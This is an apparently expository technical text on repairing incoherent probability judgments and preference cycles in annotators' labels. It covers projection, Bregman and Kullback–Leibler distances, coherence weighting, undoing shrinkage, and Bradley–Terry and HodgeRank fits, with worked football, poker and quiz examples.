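The total squared error falls by 0.03 whatever the result, because of Pythagoras' theorem. This error is the squared distance from the answers to the corner for that result. The line from the original answers to the repaired ones meets the triangle at a right angle, so the original answers, the repaired answers and any corner form a right-angled triangle. The repair therefore reduces the squared distance to the corner by the squared length of the move, which is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. When the repaired point lies on the edge of the coherent set, the angle can be wider than a right angle and the reduction larger. In the example where the repaired probability of a home win is 0, the total error falls by about 0.08 after a draw or a defeat and by 0.38 after a home win.

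Predd and colleagues prove that this happens for a whole family of error measures. A scoring rule gives a penalty for each stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if people minimise their expected penalty only by stating what they believe. (The definition also requires the penalty to change continuously with the answer.) Squared error is proper. Someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if they say 0.6 and 0.2425 if they say 0.65. Absolute error is not, since the same person expects 0.48 for saying 0.6 and only 0.47 for saying 0.65. The theorem has two parts, for any proper rule and with penalties added up over the answers:

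- If a list of answers is incoherent, some coherent list has a strictly lower total penalty in every possible outcome.
- If a list is coherent, no other list does at least as well in every possible outcome.

The proof turns penalties into distances. Write s(1, x) for the penalty for saying x when the event happens and s(0, x) for the penalty when it doesn't. For a proper rule, the function

φ(x) = −x s(1, x) − (1 − x) s(0, x)

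is strictly convex, which means that its graph curves upwards and lies above all its tangents. Let Φ be the sum of φ over all the answers. The Bregman divergence from answers f to a point v, named after the mathematician Lev Bregman, is the height of Φ at v above the tangent drawn at f:

d(v, f) = Φ(v) − Φ(f) − ∇Φ(f) · (v − f).

For squared error, φ(x) = x² − x and d is the ordinary squared distance. For any proper rule, the total penalty for f when the outcome is v equals d(v, f) plus an amount that doesn't depend on f. So lowering the penalty means moving f closer to the corner v, as measured by d.

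Now let g be the coherent point closest to f. Bregman divergences obey a version of Pythagoras's theorem:

d(y, g) ≤ d(y, f) − d(g, f) for every coherent y.

The corners are coherent points, so the penalty falls by at least d(g, f) in every outcome, and d(g, f) is positive because f is incoherent. This proves the first part. For the second, suppose f is coherent and some g has a penalty no larger than f's at every corner. The difference d(y, g) − d(y, f) is linear in y, so if it is zero or negative at every corner, it is also zero or negative at every weighted average of the corners, including f. Therefore d(f, g) ≤ d(f, f) = 0, which is possible only if g and f are the same. Rules with infinite penalties, such as the logarithmic rule, need an extra argument, which Predd and colleagues supply.

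*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) reports that the result also holds for continuous rules that don't simply add up penalties over the answers. It also identifies a condition weaker than continuity that is still enough.

The theorem guarantees an improvement in the total, but not in each answer. After a home win, the repaired 0.4 is a worse forecast of a home win than the original 0.5, but the gains on the other two answers make up for it. The total gain here is only 0.03, the largest that any replacement could guarantee. Larger gains are possible on average, but they depend on how people err. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001) measured such gains for students' weather forecasts and found them reliable.

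The theorem does have one consequence that matters for labelling, where the aim is often to recover a belief and there may be no outcome to check. The inequality holds for every coherent y, including the person's underlying belief if that belief is coherent. Suppose the person believed 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 but mistyped the last answer. Projection reduces the total squared distance to that belief from 0.09 to 0.06, even though it changes two correct answers.

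### Which distance

Each proper scoring rule comes with its own distance, and different distances can pick different closest points. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, compares two of them. One is squared distance. The other is the generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two lists c and c′ is the sum over the answers of

c log(c / c′) − c + c′.

In Pettigrew's example, an epidemiologist assigns a probability of 0.5 to a flu pandemic in a certain year and 0.1 to no pandemic. The two should sum to 1. Minimizing squared distance adds the same amount to both and gives 0.7 and 0.3. Minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplies both by the same factor and gives 0.83 and 0.17. The analyst's choice of method therefore changes the published forecast by 13 percentage points.

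The Kullback–Leibler divergence is also asymmetric, so the distance from the repaired answers to the stated ones is not the same as the distance in the other direction. Pettigrew shows that the direction makes no difference to the result when the events are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. In the football questions, "home win or draw" overlaps with the other two events, and the two directions give different results.

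Hess and Levine use a related measure, binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also counts the probability that each event does not happen:

f(p, q) = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

Each direction of the divergence f has a justification. Minimising f(p, q) over the repaired answers p, with the stated answers q held fixed, suits a person whose forecasts will be scored by the logarithmic rule, because f(p, q) is the Bregman divergence for that rule. Minimising f(q, p), again over p, suits a developer who is combining independent sources, each of which has observed a number of trials of one event and reports how often it happened. The result is then the maximum-likelihood estimate, provided that each source is weighted by its number of trials.

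These are the coherent answers closest to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 under each distance. The distance in the second row multiplies the squared change to the third answer by four.

| Distance minimised | Home win | Draw | Home win or draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| Squared, third answer weighted 4 | 0.367 | 0.267 | 0.633 |
| Generalised Kullback–Leibler, repaired to stated | 0.408 | 0.327 | 0.735 |
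| Generalised Kullback–Leibler, stated to repaired | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.750 |
| Binary Kullback–Leibler, f(p, q) | 0.394 | 0.303 | 0.697 |
| Binary Kullback–Leibler, f(q, p) | 0.392 | 0.304 | 0.696 |

For middling probabilities like these, the two binary versions give nearly the same result as squared distance, but the choice matters much more near 0 and 1. In one of Hess and Levine's examples, exactly one of three events will occur and the stated probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99. Minimising f(p, q) gives 0.01, 0.11 and 0.89, while minimising f(q, p) gives 0.04, 0.30 and 0.66. Squared distance gives 0, 0.305 and 0.695. The first version gives more weight to the near-certain 0.99, so most of the reduction falls on the 0.6.

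When there are several annotators, the choice of distance also determines whether it matters if an analyst repairs each person's answers before averaging them or averages first and repairs the result. Pettigrew's second epidemiologist gives 0.2 to a pandemic and 0.6 to none. With squared distance, the order makes no difference, and a pandemic gets a probability of 0.5 either way. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaging first gives 0.5 and repairing first gives 0.54. Pettigrew shows that the natural average to use with the divergence is a geometric one, for which the order again makes no difference.

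When Lindley and colleagues repair a list of exclusive events and their union, they adjust each answer by a share of the excess that is inversely proportional to its weight. If the third football answer has a weight of 4 and the others have a weight of 1, the shares are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 of the 0.3 excess. The first two answers fall by 0.133 each and the third rises by 0.033.

A developer could get such weights by asking people how sure they are. Lindley and colleagues asked someone to estimate their probability of dying from each of five causes, and then to give a range around each estimate. They treated the width of the range as a multiple of the standard deviation and set each weight to 1 divided by the variance. An answer whose range is half as wide as the others' therefore gets four times their weight.

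They also tried measuring distance in log-odds, reasoning that a person's errors are probably smaller, in absolute terms, near 0 and 1 than near 0.5. The five probabilities summed to 0.83 instead of 1. Minimizing squared distance raised each by 0.034, whereas their approximate log-odds repair raised the larger ones by up to 0.06 and the smallest by 0.01.

The guarantee from the previous section applies only to the error measure that matches the distance. With the weighted repair, the plain sum of squared errors rises from 0.57 to 0.61 after a home win and from 0.77 to 0.81 after a draw, though it falls to 0.61 after a defeat. The weighted sum, which counts the third error four times, falls by 0.04 in every case. So a developer should decide how to score the answers before choosing a distance, and then choose the distance that matches that score.

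### Changing as few answers as possible

Minimal change assumes instead that most of the answers are right and one or two are slips. In the football example, changing any one of the three answers can make the set coherent. The table gives the total squared error for each choice.

| Repair | Answers | Home win | Draw | Home defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
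| Raise P(A or B) to 0.9 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Lower P(B) to 0.1 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.42 | 1.22 | 0.62 |
| Lower P(A) to 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Each repair changes one answer by 0.3, so the developer cannot choose between them by the number of changes or their total size. Total size also doesn't distinguish them from projection, which changes three answers by 0.1 each, or from any other way of sharing out the excess, since the changes always add up to 0.3. The developer needs another basis for choosing, such as a belief that people judge simple events better than combinations.

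None of the three guarantees a lower total error in every outcome, as projection does. Each lowers the error in two outcomes and raises it in the third. For example, raising P(A or B) to 0.9 increases the error from 0.77 to 1.22 if neither event happens. The resulting list is still coherent, so by the second part of the theorem no other list has a lower total error in every outcome.

Weights can break the tie, but Nau (1981), comparing several measures in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, warns that with absolute changes the solution may be highly sensitive to small differences in the weights. In the football example, if a change to P(A) is weighted 1% less than a change to either of the others, P(A) takes the whole correction and drops to 0.2. If P(B) has the lower weight instead, it drops to 0.1 and P(A) stays at 0.5. The same 1% difference would barely change the result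 of minimising squared distance or the largest single change. Nau also considers this last measure, which here gives the same 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 as projection.

Minimal change does better when the questions overlap more. Suppose the person had also given a home defeat a probability of 0.1. That agrees with the 0.5 and the 0.4 but not with the 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for a defeat. Raising P(A or B) to 0.9 is now the only single change that makes all four answers coherent, and it also has the smallest total size. Projection would change all four answers, to 0.44 for a home win, 0.34 for a draw, 0.78 for either and 0.22 for a defeat.

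If the 0.6 was a typing error, minimal change corrects it, while projection spreads part of the error to three sound answers and more than doubles the probability of a defeat. If all four answers were a little noisy, minimal change keeps the noise in three of them and treats those answers as exact. With only three answers, the developer cannot tell which case applies. A fourth question at least makes a single error visible, so it is worth asking one more question than the arithmetic requires.

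### Computing the repair

One line of arithmetic is enough to repair the football probabilities, or those of any list of mutually exclusive events and their union, as long as no answer reaches 0 or 1. Other problems are harder because the number of outcomes grows quickly. If n events can occur in any combination, there are 2ⁿ outcomes, which is 1,024 for ten events and more than a billion for thirty.

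When there are few enough outcomes to list, as in a labelling form with a handful of exclusive options, standard software can easily find the closest point by adjusting the probability of each outcome. Hess and Levine put the running time at roughly the number of judgments times the number of outcomes, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the precision required.

In general, though, applying the Coherent Approximation Principle is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Even checking for coherence is hard. If someone gives a probability of 1 to each of a hundred complicated statements, their answers are coherent only if all the statements can be true together, and deciding that is a classic hard problem in computer science.

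Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this by repairing small groups of answers one at a time. They put each event in a group with its negation, and each "p and q" or "p or q" in a group with p and q, so no group has more than three members. The program projects each group in turn onto its own coherent set, then goes through the list again. No step can raise the total squared error, whatever the outcomes are.

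They tried this on 1,598 stock forecasts, built from 30 basic events, by 47 business students. It took about 10 seconds on a desktop computer of the time, while Osherson and Vardi's earlier method took several hours. The answers settled within ten passes in all five of their data sets. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* describes a later version that handled nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people.

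With this shortcut, every group can be coherent while the whole list is not. Suppose someone gives 0.5 to each of three events and 0 to each pair of them happening together. Any two of the events are coherent, as heads and tails are. But all three exclude one another, so their probabilities can sum to at most 1, and here they sum to 1.5. No group of three answers contains all three basic events, so the program would leave the contradiction in place. Adding a group that covers the three events and their pairs would let the program correct it, but would require a larger calculation.

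### Conditional probabilities

Everything so far concerns the probabilities of events, but people also give conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday. These complicate the geometry of the coherent set. Lindley and colleagues imagine a weather forecaster who gives 0.4 to rain on the first day, 0.8 to rain on the second day if the first is wet, and 0.2 to rain on both. The first two answers imply 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for rain on both days, rather than 0.2.

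The rule here, z = xy, describes a curved surface, so averages of coherent answers can be incoherent. For example, the triples (0.2, 0.2, 0.04) and (0.8, 0.8, 0.64) both obey the rule, but their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0.34), does not, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. The proof of the theorem relies on averages staying inside the coherent set, so it does not apply here. The curvature also affects the software. In a convex problem, a point that no small adjustment can improve must be the closest one, but on this surface the software may stop at such a point when a closer one exists elsewhere.

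This need not be an obstacle for a small problem. Minimising the squared changes through repeated small adjustments moves the forecaster's answers to about 0.35, 0.78 and 0.27.

The rule is linear again if the probability of the condition is known. In another example from Lindley and colleagues, a person puts the chance of an energy crisis at 0.7 overall, 0.5 if new methods of using solar energy arrive and 0.8 if they don't. The example takes the chance of the new methods to be exactly 0.5, so the two conditional answers imply 0.65 overall. Projection keeps the chance of the new methods fixed and gives a reconciled overall probability of 0.67.

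Nau proposes a workaround for the general case. Working with the probabilities of the outcomes makes the set of permitted values convex, but each conditional probability is then a ratio, which makes the distance hard to minimise. Nau removes the ratio by multiplying by its denominator. For example, the program compares 0.8 × P(first) with P(both), which are both linear in the outcome probabilities, instead of comparing 0.8 with P(both) / P(first). One version, which minimises the largest discrepancy, reduces to linear programming, a standard and fast technique for problems whose constraints and objective are linear.

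However, the multiplication changes the distance, because an error in a conditional probability now counts for less when the condition is unlikely. With squared discrepancies and equal weights, the weather forecaster's answers become roughly 0.36, 0.68 and 0.25. This lowers the conditional probability by 0.12, compared with 0.02 under the direct method. A developer who can choose the questions could avoid the problem by asking for the chance of rain on the first day and the chance of rain on both days, then calculating the conditional probability after the repair.

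## Whether the nearest coherent answer is the best estimate

Projection always lowers the total squared error, so an experiment that finds such an improvement only confirms a theorem. Experiments are still needed to learn how large the improvement is and whether another correction would do better. The experiments described here scored people's forecasts, quiz answers or judgments of card hands against true answers. None of the participants were AI annotators.

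### What repair gains by itself

Decision researchers call this repair coherentization. In *Probability bootstrapping* (1997), Osherson, Shafir and colleagues fitted coherent probabilities to people's incoherent ones in two domains. In both, the fitted probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies than the originals were. In a 2001 study, Osherson and colleagues asked undergraduates for the chances of simple and complex weather events. None of the students answered coherently, but the fitting procedure found coherent probabilities close to their answers, and such a small change guarantees only a small gain in accuracy.

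An experiment with 50 UK intelligence analysts shows how much of the gain depends on knowledge. The analysts read about a detainee from an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They were given twelve facts about the detainee, such as languages spoken, and told what share of each tribe each fact applied to. They then gave the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe. If the facts are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

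The analysts' four answers summed to 154% on average in one half of the group and 177% in the other half, which used a technique from their training for comparing hypotheses. The researchers projected each analyst's answers onto the nearest set that sums to 100%. They measured error as the average absolute difference from the Bayesian answers, which projection is not guaranteed to reduce. The table also includes two simple strategies for comparison.

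| Answers | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Random numbers after projection | 0.21 |
| Analysts' answers | 0.23 |
| Analysts' answers after projection | 0.15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 0.135 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 0.095 |
| All 50 analysts after projection, averaged | 0.09 |

Projection cut the analysts' error by 35% and the error of random numbers by 36%, because lowering a total that is far too high takes no knowledge of the tribes. An analyst who ignored the evidence and gave every tribe 25% would have done slightly better than the typical analyst did after repair. Averaging all 50 repaired sets reduced the error to about what an analyst could have achieved by copying the population shares. A developer who measures the benefit of a repair should include an uninformed baseline like these, because a large percentage reduction may only mean that the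 original totals were badly off.

Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, asked people for probabilities directly and through judgments of how the chances of events compare. They used both forecasts and events with known distributions, and repairing the judgments improved accuracy in every case. The results were less uniform when they also gave more weight to the judgments of coherent people.

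### Giving coherent people more weight

If one person's answers need less repair than another's, they may also be more accurate. Coherence weighting acts on this idea when a developer combines several people's answers. One common rule gives each person the weight

weight = e^(−β × distance),

where "distance" is how far projection moved the person's answers and β sets how severe the penalty is. A perfectly coherent person has a weight of 1. Projection moved the football answers of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 by 0.1 each, a distance of √0.03, or 0.17. That person's weight is 0.84 if β is 1, 0.18 if β is 10, and practically zero if β is 100. Suppose a second person gives the coherent answers 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The plain average of the two repaired probabilities of a home win is 0.30, and the weighted average with β = 10 is 0.23.

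Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, combined repair and weighting, and improved on a plain average of the original answers by up to 30%. Their data came from 58 psychology undergraduates, who rated four related statements on each of 60 topics. One topic was the first person on the moon:

- Neil Armstrong was the first.
- Neil Armstrong was not the first.
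- Buzz Aldrin was the first.
- Either Armstrong or Aldrin was the first.

The 30% doesn't show how much the weights contributed. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same data, repairing everyone's answers before comparing weighted with unweighted averages, so that any difference came from the weights. In simulated groups of up to 100, drawn from the students with replacement, weighting cut the mean absolute error by up to 21.4%.

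That best case used groups of 100 and weighted coherence so heavily that the most coherent students in effect decided the answer to each question. Collins and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each condition, but all used the same 58 students and 60 topics, so the simulations don't measure how much the gain would vary with other people or questions. Among the intelligence analysts, weighting did slightly worse than a plain average.

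Question order made a large difference. Thirty of the students rated one statement from every topic before rating a second from any topic, so related statements were far apart. The other 28 rated all four statements on a topic in a row. In simulated groups of two, weighting beat the plain average more than 82% of the time with every rule when related statements were far apart, but as little as 59% of the time with some rules when they were together.

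Collins and colleagues suggest that coherence is informative here because it is harder to achieve when the earlier answers are 60 questions back. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will give 1 to Armstrong, 0 to Aldrin and 1 to "either", whenever the questions come up. A student who is guessing has to remember the earlier guesses to make the answers add up. When the statements appear together, the guessing student can do the arithmetic on the spot and look as coherent as the one who knows.

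Spacing can't expose everyone whose answers are coherent but wrong. A student who is certain that Aldrin was first gives 0, 1 and 1, which is just as coherent as the correct answers. Another student, who doesn't know, gives 0.5 to every statement. These answers pass a check on opposites, because the probabilities for "Armstrong was first" and "Armstrong was not first" sum to 1. They fail a check that uses Armstrong, Aldrin and "either", because 0.5 and 0.5 don't sum to 0.5. With β = 10, the second check would reduce this student's weight to about 0.06. Karvetski and colleagues got their best results from the second check alone, which suggests choosing related questions so that identical answers break a rule.

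Collins and colleagues also tested whether students who were coherent on some topics were better judges of others. For each topic, they weighted each student's judgments by the student's coherence on the other 59 topics. This hardly reduced the error when related statements appeared together, and reduced it only slightly and unevenly when they were far apart. Fan and colleagues similarly found that weighting by coherence helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones. A student's knowledge of the moon landing makes their judgments about it coherent, but that coherence gives the developer little reason to trust them on another topic.

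The weights carried over better in four experiments in which 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two species of turtle. Participants received some of the probabilities, such as how common each species was and how often each carried a certain gene, and had to supply the rest, which follow from Bayes' theorem. Collins and colleagues found that weighting cut the error by up to 38.0%. Coherence on one type of probability also helped predict accuracy on the other. People get accurate answers in this task by applying the rules of probability, so coherence is a cause of accuracy as well as a sign of it. Someone who can apply the rules to one question can usually apply them to the next.

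Even so, the most severe weights sometimes did worse in groups of 100 than in groups of 25. Four participants answered 0.5 throughout, which was coherent in this task but off by about 0.25 on average. Larger groups were more likely to include one of them, and a severe rule gave that person as much influence as someone who had done the calculation. Collins and colleagues recommend the exponential rule shown above because a developer can moderate it by lowering β.

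Most annotation work probably resembles the quiz more than the turtles. A person who judges whether a medical claim is true relies on medical knowledge, and coherent judgments about the claim may be a sign of that knowledge. For a label with no correct answer, such as how offensive a joke is, neither mechanism clearly applies.

### Older studies that found no link

Coherence weighting should work only if coherent people tend to be accurate. George Wright, Peter Ayton and others compared coherence and accuracy in a series of studies between 1987 and 1994 and found no consistent correlation. Collins and colleagues point out that the samples were too small to detect one reliably. The measures also didn't match, because the accuracy score added up errors in both directions, while in the coherence score a total that was too high could cancel one that was too low.

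A later survey of 125 professional economists asked about the risks of prostate cancer and the meaning of a positive test. The correlation between coherence and accuracy was −0.06. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) simulated this survey with the Bayesian sampler, the model in which people judge probabilities from a few mental samples. Simulated people who drew more samples were both more coherent and more accurate, but the expected correlation with these questions was only 0.09. A survey of 125 people had about a 21% chance of detecting it.

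They then ran a study better suited to finding a link. In Texas hold'em poker, the "flop" is three shared cards dealt face up. Participants estimated how many flops in 1,000 would contain cards of one, two or three suits. These are the only possibilities, so the estimates should sum to 1,000. Two more sets of three questions dealt with ranks and with runs of consecutive cards. Participants also answered three equivalent sets about coloured balls in an urn. They had at most a minute per question, to discourage them from calculating the answer.

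In the poker study, Zhu and colleagues compared coherence on one set of three questions with accuracy on another, which made 30 comparisons in each group. They avoided comparing the two on the same answers because perfectly accurate answers are always coherent, so a correlation can appear even when everyone answers at random. They found this problem in a 1994 study of snooker forecasts. When they simulated random forecasts, two of that study's three measures of incoherence still correlated with accuracy, at about 0.2.

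| Group | People | Significantly positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 45 | 25 |
| Amateurs | 37 | 16 |
| Experts | 186 | 27 |

No correlation was significantly negative. The experts were also more coherent and more accurate than the other two groups. Within each group, however, adjusting for recent poker experience or for understanding of gambling hardly changed the correlations, so expertise doesn't seem to explain them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some people draw more samples because they have more mental capacity or make more effort, but they didn't measure either directly.

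This result can be reconciled with the quiz because the poker questions have much more in common than the quiz topics do. All six sets of poker questions call for the same kind of reasoning about random draws from a known collection, so a person who takes care over one set will probably do well on the others. If a developer wants to use an annotator's coherence on some questions to judge their answers to others, the questions need to draw on the same knowledge or skill.

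### Recovering a belief or predicting an event

The experiments compare answers with the truth, but a developer may want to know what the annotator believes. Lindley and colleagues treat these aims separately, but in both cases they imagine a person who has coherent beliefs and reports them imperfectly, and an investigator who reasons about that person with Bayes' theorem.

The internal approach treats the answers as noisy readings of the person's belief:

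P(belief given answers) ∝ P(answers given belief) × P(belief).

The external approach treats them as evidence about the event itself, as a doctor might treat the reading of an instrument:

P(event given answers) ∝ P(answers given event) × P(event).

(The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".) The surveyor's least-squares argument for projection is a special case of the internal approach.

Suppose a person gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.3 to its not happening. The second answer implies a probability of 0.7 for the event. Lindley and colleagues work in log-odds, where 0.6 becomes 0.41 and 0.7 becomes 0.85. If the two answers are equally reliable and the investigator knew little about the person's belief beforehand, the best estimate is the midpoint, 0.63, which corresponds to a probability of 0.65. Projection also gives 0.65.

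To predict the event, the investigator also needs to know how the person's beliefs relate to what happens. Suppose that:

- the investigator thought beforehand that the event was as likely as not;
- the person's belief averages a log-odds of 1 (a probability of 0.73) for events that happen and −1 (0.27) for events that don't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases;
- each stated answer differs from the belief by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2.

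The log-odds of the event are then

2 × 1 × 0.63 / (1² + 0.2²/2),

which is about 1.2, or a probability of 0.77. The midpoint of 0.63 is much closer to 1 than to −1, so answers like these come more often from events that happen. The difference between 0.65 and 0.77 reflects the person's assumed record, which is that of somebody too cautious. If their beliefs averaged only 0.25 and −0.25 in the two cases, the same answers would give 0.58.

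Coherent answers can need this kind of correction too. Lindley and colleagues describe a weather forecaster who always gives a 0.6 chance of rain before a wet day and 0.4 before a dry one. No projection would change those numbers, but an investigator who knows the pattern can be certain of rain after hearing 0.6.

The right way to repair a training label depends on what the label is supposed to record. If annotators are judging how offensive a reply is, the developer probably wants to record what they believe. If they are estimating whether a piece of code will run, the developer wants to know whether it will run, and can measure the annotators' accuracy by running some of the code. In the second case, projecting their estimates onto the nearest coherent answer leaves their caution or overconfidence in the labels.

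Extra questions also make the estimate more precise, but how much more depends on whether the errors are independent. Lindley and colleagues measure precision as 1 divided by the variance. In their energy-crisis example, a person gives one overall probability and two conditional ones. The repaired overall probability is three times as precise as the original if the errors are independent, but only 1.5 times as precise if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. It is 0.67 in both cases, so the developer can't judge how far to rely on it from the number alone. In the extreme case, a person works out the second answer by subtracting the first from 1, so the answers are always coherent but the second adds no information.

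Lindley and colleagues raise the obvious objection themselves: if people are incoherent, the investigator's own judgments about reliability may be too, and someone would have to repair those first. They reply that the process has to assume coherence somewhere, and that a person can be more careful when reflecting with pencil and paper than when giving the first answers. They also concede that the quantities the investigator needs may be very hard to assess. This is a serious problem for the external approach in particular, which needs a record of what a person tends to believe when an event happens and when it doesn't.

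Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, argue that some judgment about reliability is unavoidable, because there are indefinitely many ways to make a set of answers coherent and the laws of probability don't determine which to choose. One of their examples is a US defence official who had to estimate how many Soviet soldiers were in Eastern Europe. The official could multiply the number of installations by the number of soldiers at each, or take an earlier count and allow for growth, and different methods gave quite different results. Besides Bayesian updating, Brown and Lindley consider asking how far each answer would be likely to shift on further reflection, and adjusting the most stable answers least. Ordinary projection also involves a judgment about reliability, since it treats every answer as equally reliable.

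### When every answer leans the same way

Projection is also less suitable when the errors have a common direction. The Bayesian sampler pulls every answer towards 0.5, so its errors don't average out to zero. Suppose a person believes that four mutually exclusive events, which cover all the possibilities, have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With ten mental samples per question (N = 10) and b = 1, the average answers and three possible corrections are as follows.

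| | Leading event | Each of the others | Total | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.700 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Average answers | 0.667 | 0.167 | 1.167 | 0.0144 |
| Projection, squared distance | 0.625 | 0.125 | 1.000 | 0.0075 |
| Each answer divided by the total | 0.571 | 0.143 | 1.000 | 0.0220 |
| Shrinkage undone | 0.700 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0 |

Projection cuts the total squared error by about half, since the three smaller answers improve by more in total than the largest one worsens. The largest answer, for the leading event, was already too low. Projection lowers it further, raising its error from 0.033 to 0.075. If the developer cares most about how confident the annotator was in the leading event, the repair has made the label worse.

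Projection subtracts the same amount from every answer, so the differences between answers stay the same. The annotator believes the leading event's probability is 0.6 higher than each of the others, but the gap in their answers is 0.5 both before and after the repair. Each answer starts one-sixth of the way from the annotator's belief to 0.5 and ends one-sixth of the way from that belief to 0.25. A model trained on the repaired answers would still learn that the annotator was less sure than they were.

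Dividing every answer by the total, a common way to make probabilities sum to 1, does worse here. It lowers the largest answer the most, and that was the one that needed to rise. The repair increases the total squared error but reduces the error on the Kullback–Leibler measure that matches this method.

Reversing the sampler's formula recovers the belief exactly:

belief = (answer × (N + 2b) − b) / N.

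For the leading event this is (0.667 × 12 − 1)/10, or 0.7. Only the ratio of b to N affects the result, so the developer doesn't need to know them separately. If the model is right, the developer can work out the ratio from the average total. For four events that cover every possibility, the total exceeds 1 by 2b/(N + 2b) on average, so an excess of 0.167 means that b is a tenth of N.

A single set of answers is too noisy for this estimate. If the person draws fresh samples for each question, the total has a standard deviation of 0.18, which is larger than the excess. The noise also makes the reversal less useful, even when the developer knows the ratio. The next table gives the expected total squared error for one person's answers and for the average of ten people who share the same belief. Projection in the table uses only the rule that the four answers sum to 1.

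| Correction | One person | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.018 |
| Projection | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Shrinkage undone | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Shrinkage undone, then projection | 0.036 | 0.004 |

For one person's answers, projection alone gives the best result, because undoing the shrinkage amplifies the noise along with the belief. Averaging ten people's answers removes most of the noise but leaves the shrinkage, so undoing the shrinkage then matters more than projection. In a case like this, projection is therefore enough for a developer with one annotator per item, while a developer with many has reason to try estimating the shrinkage first.

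That estimate depends on shrinkage being the cause of the excess. The wording of the questions probably contributed a lot to the Tel Aviv doctors' total of 164%, for example. A developer who attributed the whole excess to shrinkage would calculate b/(N + 2b) as 0.32. Undoing that much shrinkage turns the doctors' 14% for death in hospital into −50%. A negative probability makes the mistake obvious, but if the wording had a smaller effect, the corrected numbers could look reasonable and still be wrong.

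Estimating the shrinkage from questions with known answers is safer. A developer could include a few such questions and compare people's answers with the true probabilities. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, for instance, poker players overestimated the smallest probabilities and underestimated the largest, as the sampler predicts. But people may draw more mental samples for cards than for the items they are labelling, which would make the correction too weak, or fewer, which would make it too strong.

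## Repairing preference cycles

Suppose an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the developer trains a Bradley–Terry model on these three labels without repairing the cycle, the labels cancel out and all three responses get the same score. Repairing the cycle takes extra work, so it should give a better result than this tie.

### What fitting does by itself

With equal scores, each of the three labels adds 0.69 to the training loss, for a total of 2.08. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C would match two labels, which would add 0.31 each, but the third would add 2.13, for a total of 2.75. Equal scores give the lowest possible loss because each response has one win and one loss, which push its score up and down equally.

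For any set of labels, the best-fitting scores satisfy

Σ n(i, j) σ(r(i) − r(j)) = wins of i, for every response i,

where the sum runs over the other responses j, and n(i, j) is the number of times annotators compared i with j. In words, the number of wins that the model predicts for each response equals the number it had. If annotators compared all the pairs equally often, the scores therefore put the responses in order of their wins.

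Fitting is also a form of projection, because it finds the vote shares closest to the recorded ones, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, among all those that Bradley–Terry scores can produce. The three labels by themselves only pull the scores of A, B and C together. A real reward model computes its scores from the text, so it may still separate the three because of what it learned from other prompts.

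A tie is reasonable if the annotator can hardly tell the responses apart, but it wastes information if the annotator was sure of one label and nearly indifferent about another, or if labels on other responses show which of the three labels is wrong.

### Least squares and minimal change

Suppose the labelling screen also records how strong each preference is, and the annotator prefers A to B by 2 points, B to C by 1 and C to A by 1. HodgeRank, a method that Xiaoye Jiang, Lek-Heng Lim and others published in 2011, looks for scores whose differences come as close as possible to these strengths. It minimises

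(a − b − 2)² + (b − c − 1)² + (c − a − 1)².

When annotators have compared every pair, the solution gives each response a score equal to the total of its winning margins minus the total of its losing margins, divided by the number of responses. A wins by 2 and loses by 1, so its score is 1/3. C wins by 1 and loses by 1, so its score is 0, and B's score is −1/3. The ranking is A, C, B, although the annotator preferred B to C and C to A.

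| Label | Recorded strength | Difference in scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| B over C | 1 | −1/3 | 4/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −1/3 | 4/3 |

The last column is a pure cycle, in which each response beats the next by the same margin. No scores can reproduce any part of it. The squared strengths sum to 6, and the scores account for only 0.67 of that, so the remaining 89% is cyclic. With a cycle this large, a developer might reasonably decide not to train on a ranking of these three responses.

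Repairing cycles with HodgeRank often changes little. If the strengths were log-odds from many votes, the winning responses' vote shares would be 88%, 73% and 73%. A Bradley–Terry fit to those shares gives A, C and B scores of 0.20, 0 and −0.20, the same order as HodgeRank. If the labels record only which response won and every pair has one label, HodgeRank and Bradley–Terry both rank the responses by wins minus losses.

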